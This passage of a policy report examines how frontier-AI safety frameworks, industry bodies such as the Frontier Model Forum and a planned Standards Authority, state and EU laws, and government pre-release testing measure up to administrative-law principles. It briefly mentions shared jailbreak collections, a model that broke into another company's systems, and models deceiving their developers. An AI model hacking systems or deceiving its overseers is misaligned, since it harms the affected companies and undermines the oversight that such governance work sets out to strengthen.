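| Principle | What it requires | Codex | Developers' frameworks |
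|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice, access to drafts and time for written comments | Largely meets it, with two rounds of comments, but has held secret ballots | Partly meet it: developers publish final texts but rarely drafts |
| Openness | Membership open to relevant bodies from at least all WTO members, at every stage | Meets it for governments | Do not meet it |
| Impartiality and consensus | No favour to particular suppliers or countries; an effort to reconcile opposing views | Partly meets it; narrow votes have decided some standards | Do not meet it: a supplier writes the rules |
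| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that respond to regulatory needs and new science, and focus on performance where possible | Partly meets it; relies on expert assessments but can be very slow | Partly meet it: developers revise them often and base many rules on what models can do |
| Coherence | No duplication of, or conflict with, other international standards | Largely meets it; trade law gives it a defined role in food safety | Do not meet it: each company sets its own thresholds |
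| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Partly meets it, through its trust fund | No sign that they meet it |

Safety frameworks do best on relevance. OpenAI can respond to a new kind of cyberattack within days because it doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company, whereas Codex would still be deciding which committee should handle the problem.

A developer could fix some of the other failings on its own. It could publish drafts, allow 60 days for comments (the period the WTO committee recommends for proposed national regulations) and pay for health ministries in poorer countries to take part. It could also explain how its thresholds correspond to those of its competitors. But it cannot meet the standards of openness and impartiality while it keeps the final say, because those standards require a body in which others help make the decision.

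## Do industry forums and the planned standards body meet the standards?

Companies can attend Codex meetings and advise national delegations, but only governments vote. In the bodies where AI developers agree on common safety practice, the companies make the decisions themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that these were still its six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

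The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. Representatives of the members make up its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each company, four of whom work in policy or public affairs, and reports operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund that the founding companies set up with philanthropic donors. One of the fund's grants paid for a 322-question test on virus research, which regulators and academics can also use.

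Only developers can join the Frontier Model Forum. Its 2024 page *Membership* required a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to society, to show that its safety reviews could delay or stop a release, and to fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a group of careful companies, but they give a health ministry or a hospital association no way to join.

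Much of what the Forum publishes is guidance on terms and methods, such as how to classify different kinds of biological safety test, but some of it comes closer to rule-making. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus among companies on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep to themselves. Outside biosafety experts took part in the working group behind these briefs, but the Forum does not appear to have posted drafts for public comment.

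The Frontier Model Forum does comment on other people's drafts. It lists four responses to US government consultations between September 2024 and September 2025, so its staff know how notice and comment works as commenters.

The Frontier Model Forum once planned to involve outsiders more. When it started, it promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months and to consult civil society within weeks. Neither the Forum's current account of its governance nor its latest annual report mentions an advisory board.

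### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange some safety information in confidence. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026 the companies had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part.

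These exchanges should stay private, since a list of working jailbreaks would be most useful to criminals. But the Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to requests that could serve either research or an attack. If a filter blocks a virologist's legitimate questions, she can't object to that guidance unless she knows it exists. The Forum could publish its general principles for handling scientists' requests and still keep the examples secret.

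The grades below use the same scale as the ratings of individual developers. Everything the Forum does to meet the principles appears to be voluntary.

| Principle | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Partly meets it | Publishes its members, directors, revenue and finished guidance; keeps drafts and some guidance private |
| Participation | Partly meets it | Consults experts of its choice; no sign of public comment on its own drafts |
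| Reason-giving | Partly meets it | Its briefs and technical reports explain their advice; no sign that it answers objections |
| Legality | Partly meets it | Has membership criteria, but they are loose, and it has published no procedure for dealing with a member that stops meeting them |
| Review | Does not appear to meet it | No published way for an outsider to complain or ask for an independent review |

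The Forum could reasonably reply that it only gives advice, which members may ignore. Kingsbury's exception for technical coordination probably covers its work on definitions. The exception is less convincing for a common threshold or a common view of what the public may see, because those affect people outside the Forum.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later be required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority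 (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The White House considered a version of this and drafted an executive order, which stalled. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

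The fullest public account of the plan is second-hand. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
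- deciding who is qualified to audit them

The third job could do a lot of good. Where a framework says only that a company "may consider" a safeguard, a common text saying it "must" adopt the safeguard would make breaches much easier to show.

People discussed for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible science advisers. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. The Authority would need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as Anthropic's for its external reviewers.

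Most of the design was still open in late September. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to others, including the government's own testers. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first evaluations, though the Authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. By early December the three companies did not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a draft standard.

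The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them, who could take part and whom they would protect. Cohere has its own interest here, and its framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. But his complaint would be much harder to make against a body that had published its draft rules and invited Cohere to comment.

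### A "morally binding" commitment

At the end of September the White House produced its own agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after their executives met Trump. Nvidia and xAI do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

Duball outlines the commitment's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outsiders are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress reports on the controls.

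OpenAI already has such a committee, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders assess some of their work. The commitment could change more at xAI, which does not appear to have published an outside review of a release decision.

The reported audit terms are so general that they settle none of the six design questions that Homewood and colleagues set out for compliance reviews. A company could choose a friendly auditor, show it a few documents and keep the result private without clearly breaking its commitment.

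The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but catching people who misuse a model is different from checking whether its developer kept a promise. Zuckerberg described the commitment as a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considered it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

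A moral commitment can still be useful. British parliamentarians relied on the voluntary Seoul pledge when they accused Google DeepMind of releasing a model without a safety report. They could do so because the accusation concerned a specific document and date. Critics will find it harder to use a promise of "robust internal controls".

### How the government supervises FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to it. It writes rules for brokers, inspects and fines them, and can expel a firm, which generally forces the firm to close.

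To put an important new rule into force, FINRA usually has to file the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments from anyone and then decides whether to approve it. The SEC normally decides within 45 to 90 days of publication, but can take up to 240 if it has serious doubts. Some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

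A FINRA panel hears a disciplinary case against a broker, and a second body within FINRA can review the panel's decision. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which looks at the case afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. A federal appeals court can then review the SEC's decision.

The planned Authority would start without any of this supervision.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority, as reported |
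|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| New rules | Need the SEC's approval after public comment, with some exceptions | No public agency approves them; no comment procedure reported |
| Board | Public members must outnumber industry members | Undecided |
| Funding | Mainly the industry | Hassabis expected most of it to come from the industry |
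| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a court | None reported |

Without the SEC, the FINRA model is mainly companies paying experts to write and apply common rules. This has some value, because an industry body can pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models. But the government supplies or requires most of the features that might persuade an outsider to trust FINRA.

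The founders could recreate several of them voluntarily. They could give people from outside the industry a majority on the board, post draft rules for 60 days and appoint an independent appeals panel whose decisions bind the Authority, much as ICANN's bylaws provide. They could also copy FINRA's fast track by putting urgent safety rules into force at once and taking comments afterwards. But they can't make anyone join, and a developer that dislikes a rule could leave. The Authority would then depend on customers and insurers caring about its approval.

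A majority of outsiders on the board may not be enough either. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift" at FINRA, where the public members' changing interests can pull the board away from the public's priorities. It compares a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the firms whose securities they rated. It proposes that only neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This departs from FINRA's model, but it addresses the financial incentive directly and doesn't need a statute.

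Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House's control, which an administration could use to favour friendly companies or punish critics. This is a serious argument against putting the government in charge. But a body can be independent of the president without being independent of the companies that founded it, and the planned Authority has yet to show how it would be independent of its founders.

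Even a faithful copy of FINRA would serve some affected outsiders badly. The right to appeal helps a broker who thinks a penalty is too harsh, but not a customer who thinks it is too light. ICANN's review process has a similar gap. FINRA is also a national institution. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Countries with less influence in Washington would have more reason to hesitate.

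### *Alpine* and the limits of private power

Courts have recently questioned how much FINRA may do before the SEC reviews its actions. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, over its treatment of customers, including a $5,000 monthly account fee, and ordered it to stop these practices. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA accused it of disobeying the order to stop and opened a faster proceeding that could expel it immediately. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private company wield this kind of government power.

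In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking a review had passed. A private body may help a public agency regulate, but the agency has to stay in control, and it has little control if its review comes after the firm has gone out of business. The court was ruling on a request for a temporary order, so it found only that Alpine was likely to win this point. Alpine also wanted FINRA's proceeding halted, but the court let it continue in the meantime. One judge would have halted it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

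The ruling matters for Hassabis's original plan. If the law one day barred companies from releasing a model in the United States without the Authority's approval, a refusal could put a small developer out of business, as expulsion would have done to Alpine. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a public agency would probably need the chance to review the refusal before it took effect. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, partly because it gave them power over their own competitors. A statute that made Cohere obey rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be open to the same objection.

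A purely voluntary Authority would avoid this problem, because the Constitution restricts the delegation of government power and the Authority would have none. The founders would then have to rely on agreement among competitors, which raises a different legal problem.

### Can rivals legally agree on safety?

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as a deal between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason if AI developers agreed on a common test for bioweapon risk. An agreement not to release a stronger model before next summer looks much more like a limit on output.

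A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal under antitrust law. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A developer that defended a joint slowdown by pointing to the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

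Standard-setting is usually lawful, but that depends partly on how the body makes its decisions. In 1980, for example, an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code, which many governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote no. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies. It explained that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure stops members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

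Congress later wrote this idea into a 2004 statute, which lets a standards organisation limit its exposure to antitrust damages if it notifies the government and its procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. These procedural requirements overlap heavily with the principles of global administrative law. The Forum, with its closed board, would not qualify, and a three-company Authority would have to change substantially to qualify.

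On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since its merger with SpaceX). The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors. Executives who make similar public statements have not necessarily agreed to anything, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence. They may point to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which reported that three of the companies had been talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September. But those talks were reportedly about a standards body, which is different from an agreement to slow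 development.

The developers disagree about how much the law restricts them. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give companies more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests.

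Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the government should regulate AI directly instead, because developers had shown they would not avoid the dangers on their own. The experts disagreed most sharply over whether current law is enough. Some thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety work from a cartel. One doubted this, arguing from the engineers' case that agencies and courts may not be allowed to weigh added safety against lost competition. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

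Several of them recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department normally publishes the request along with its answer, so if the Authority's founders asked for a letter, they would have to describe their membership rules and voting procedures publicly before they started, which they have not yet done. A letter would reassure them somewhat about a shared testing standard, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The department would be much less likely to respond favourably to a plan to delay releases together.

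## What do statutes, regulators and courts add?

California's attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its safety commitments, and New York's will be able to from January 2027. The European Commission can impose much larger fines. None of the industry's own bodies can fine a developer for this.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legal text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models that only its staff use. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments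 and of how far outsiders took part in those assessments.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies most of this. It differs mainly in that it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, imposes higher fines for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules.

The EU's AI Act is binding but general. CSIS counts four duties in it for companies with the most powerful models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can point to it as evidence of compliance, and others must satisfy the EU's AI Office in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,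 and Meta refused to sign.

| Duty | California | New York | EU Act and code | Principle it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | Yes, with explained redactions | Yes, with explained redactions | Full text goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary where that helps to reduce risk | Transparency |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Transparency, mainly towards the government |
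| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign | Legality |
| Justify changes | Within 30 days of a material change | Within 30 days of a material change | In a change log that explains each update | Reason-giving |
| Use outside assessors | Optional | Optional | Required, with exceptions | Review |
| Invite comments before a change | No | No | No | Participation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Gives the other duties force |

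Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Much of the new information goes only to officials. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymous yearly totals, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office may review those reports but is required to review only the ones from developers.

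California's definition of an incident is also narrow. If a model breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, as happened at Hugging Face, the developer probably has to report this to the state only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Legislators have found outside review the hardest duty to keep in their bills. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis lists that requirement among the provisions the bill's sponsors dropped to address opponents' concerns. New York removed a similar clause. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois, which has since enacted a similar law, is the only one of the three states to require outside audits.

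### What is in force?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

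By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours federal control, explains that lawsuits are a slow alternative because each can challenge only one law.

Legislators then proposed to combine federal safety duties with limits on the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an early draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly. In July, six House members from both parties introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee (LegiScan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves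 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new version would still override state safeguards. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, do not expect this to end the patchwork of state laws, though they think it could bring a federal standard.

SB 53 can also be overridden without a new statute, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Pentagon could in principle negotiate contract terms that remove some of the law's protections.

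### Does the law reward vague promises?

The state laws make a developer's promises enforceable but let the developer decide what to promise. A developer must describe its capability thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that these laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach as the right starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its automated-research threshold, which supports AEI's argument to some extent, since a legislature could hardly have kept up.

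But the laws give companies a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes a certain test, while another writes that it "may consider" stopping. If both models pass and both companies continue training, only the first has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem, but it makes precise commitments legally riskier.

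A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document by writing a separate one for compliance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. SB 53 partly closes this gap by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that knowingly and falsely claimed to filter every user's requests could be fined even if the claim appeared only in its voluntary policy. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not stop a company from withdrawing a promise it made sincerely.

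The duty to justify changes is similarly limited. Neither state defines a good justification, so a company could meet the requirement with a paragraph that would fail the *State Farm* test. It can also apply a new rule for up to 30 days before publishing it.

Some provisions do constrain what a company's framework says. A framework that skips one of the ten subjects does not comply. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, treats the two requirements as identical, and companies will probably write one document for both states. New York's wording would still give its attorney general a better argument against an evasive framework. The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to define levels of risk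 in measurable terms and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. The company still proposes the level, but the AI Office can challenge it.

The size of the fines matters too. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law's main duties cover, and delaying a major release could easily cost more. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

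### How the EU drafted its code

The EU's code covers mostly the same topics as a company framework, and its drafting shows that public consultation on capability thresholds is possible. The AI Office invited companies, academics, civil society groups and others to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

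The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants could comment on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The process took a little over nine months, compared with five years for the Basel Committee's capital rules.

Participants did not have equal access. In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large AI developers had private workshops with the experts in charge. Civil society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for the questions they wanted answered. The Commission also published no further draft in the four months before the final text, when companies were lobbying hard.

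CSIS reports that companies complained that the duty to use outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". The final code keeps the duty but excuses a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

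CSIS also found that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent when the EU, American states and companies developed their similar rules. The EU consulted far more widely on its rules than any of the five developers has on its framework, but a health ministry in Lagos or Jakarta was still unlikely to influence the result.

### Who can go to court?

Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53. New York gives its attorney general the same role and expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. If the Midas Project thinks a developer has broken its statutory framework, it can ask the attorney general to act, but American courts very rarely force an enforcer to bring a case.

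Employees have more power than affected outsiders. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. If the company punishes them for reporting, they can sue, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. New York dropped the whistleblower protections from its own law before it was final, according to CSIS.

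In Europe, the Commission enforces the duties on powerful models. A business that builds its products on someone else's model has a specific right to complain to the AI Office, but people who merely face a risk from the model do not. A developer that is fined can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine in full. This is the kind of review that administrative law is meant to provide, but it is not available to a hospital that fears an attack.

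Neither can simply ask a court to review the developer's own decision. The US Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, which it defines as authorities of the US government. The constitutional right to due process also applies almost entirely to government action. OpenAI's decision to release Astra was not made by an agency or any other part of government.

English courts are slightly more flexible. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Takeover Panel, a private body that supervised company takeovers without statutory power. The government had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of creating a regulator. Six years later, the same court refused to review the Jockey Club, which controlled British horse racing, because the government had not made it part of a system of public regulation. An AI developer that governs only its own models looks more like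 the Jockey Club, and probably has an even weaker public role. An industry standards body that a government relied on would look more like the Panel.

Outsiders must rely on laws written for other purposes. Consumer law can make a voluntary statement enforceable, as American regulators have shown with privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier settlement over its privacy promises. But consumer law protects people who buy or use a product, and the victims of an engineered disease may have done neither.

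The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are testing a broader theory in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

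The first obstacle is standing. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by accepting that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss, as long as the time isn't spent on the lawsuit itself.

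The remedy may be a bigger obstacle. A judge reviewing an agency's decision can send it back if it is badly explained, but Public Citizen wants a court to stop an entire line of work. California judges sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to run an industry or settle complex economic policy. A narrower claim might do better. The unfair competition law also lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes, so someone could try to use a breach of SB 53 to get a court order instead of a fine. The company would argue that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and it is unclear who would win.

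Investors have the strongest private claims over misleading statements. If the registration document for a public share sale contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This may help explain why Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold.

Vague wording also protects companies from shareholder lawsuits. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because such codes are "inherently aspirational". A company whose safety framework is full of "aims" and "may consider" could raise the same defence. Even a successful lawsuit would only compensate investors for their financial losses, without requiring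 the company to make its model safer.

### Government testing before release

Public control can also fail the tests of administrative law. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access up to 30 days before a release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

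But on 12 June the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the resulting system works as licensing in practice. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

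An ordinary licensing law would list the criteria, provide an appeal and require officials to give unsuccessful applicants reasons. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. A developer cannot easily plan to meet criteria it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat a favoured company more leniently than a critic.

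Anthropic would also have had difficulty taking its case to court. The main American export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from notice and comment and from the usual judicial review, though a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Foreign customers were in a worse position. A hospital in Kenya that used one of these models to look for flaws in its software could have lost access overnight, with no say in the decision.

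Officials may have had good reasons to act quickly and keep some evidence secret, but those reasons don't explain why they could not publish general criteria, the way OpenAI publishes its own thresholds. The government was therefore less open about its criteria than the companies it was supervising.

### Supervised private verifiers

ARI's blueprint for a federal law tries to control both the companies and the government. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following a weak framework.

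Examiners would then ask two separate questions: whether the company follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first, but the government would always answer the second itself. ARI thinks that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, so it proposes three phases:

1. The government examines every developer.
2. The government and an accredited verifier both examine the developer for each type of risk. The developer chooses the verifier.
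3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer for each type of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The second examiner is meant to discourage developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. If the two examiners disagreed, the government would decide. It would also continue to do some examinations itself in every phase, so that its staff kept the skills needed to check the verifiers' work.

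The blueprint also limits emergency powers. Senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to defend its June action against Anthropic before a judge within three days.

One weak point is ARI's rule that new standards may never leave the public with a smaller margin of safety than the old ones. The rule would prevent developers from backing away from commitments, as they have from their promises to pause. But nobody can yet measure that margin reliably, so companies and officials would argue about whether a changed test was looser or better.

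The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a federal official would license and oversee the verifiers, and companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could share in enforcement. In *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, Trahan's office argued that sharing enforcement with the states would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". State enforcement would help if a president's administration preferred not to enforce the law against a friendly company.

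ARI's plan would give affected outsiders some influence over the standards, because a federal agency normally has to publish binding standards in draft and answer the main comments. They would have less influence over individual cases. Incident reports and whistleblowers could prompt an extra examination of a developer. Congress could also allow complaints from outside organisations to prompt one, so that a hospital association, for example, could ask for an examination.

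## Would these procedures improve safety or only lend legitimacy?

A federal agency that invited comments on AI safety standards would give outsiders a say, but requiring agencies to take comments, give reasons and undergo review is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. Supporters of such requirements in American rule-making say they encourage public deliberation, guard against arbitrary decisions, make agencies accountable to Congress and the public, and bring in useful information (Raso 2019). Nobody appears to have tested whether these procedures make AI models safer, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of regulation. Critics in those fields argue that procedure can legitimise bad decisions, cause delay, favour the rich and expose secrets.

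### Does procedure dignify private power?

The United States lost the shrimp case at the WTO because it had not given the exporting countries a hearing. According to the trade scholar Greg Shaffer, quoted in Chimni's *Co-Option and Resistance* (2005), the State Department then rewrote its procedures to satisfy the ruling but still required shrimpers in developing countries to use devices that let turtles escape. Chimni points out that the United States had to negotiate with the exporting countries but did not have to reach an agreement.

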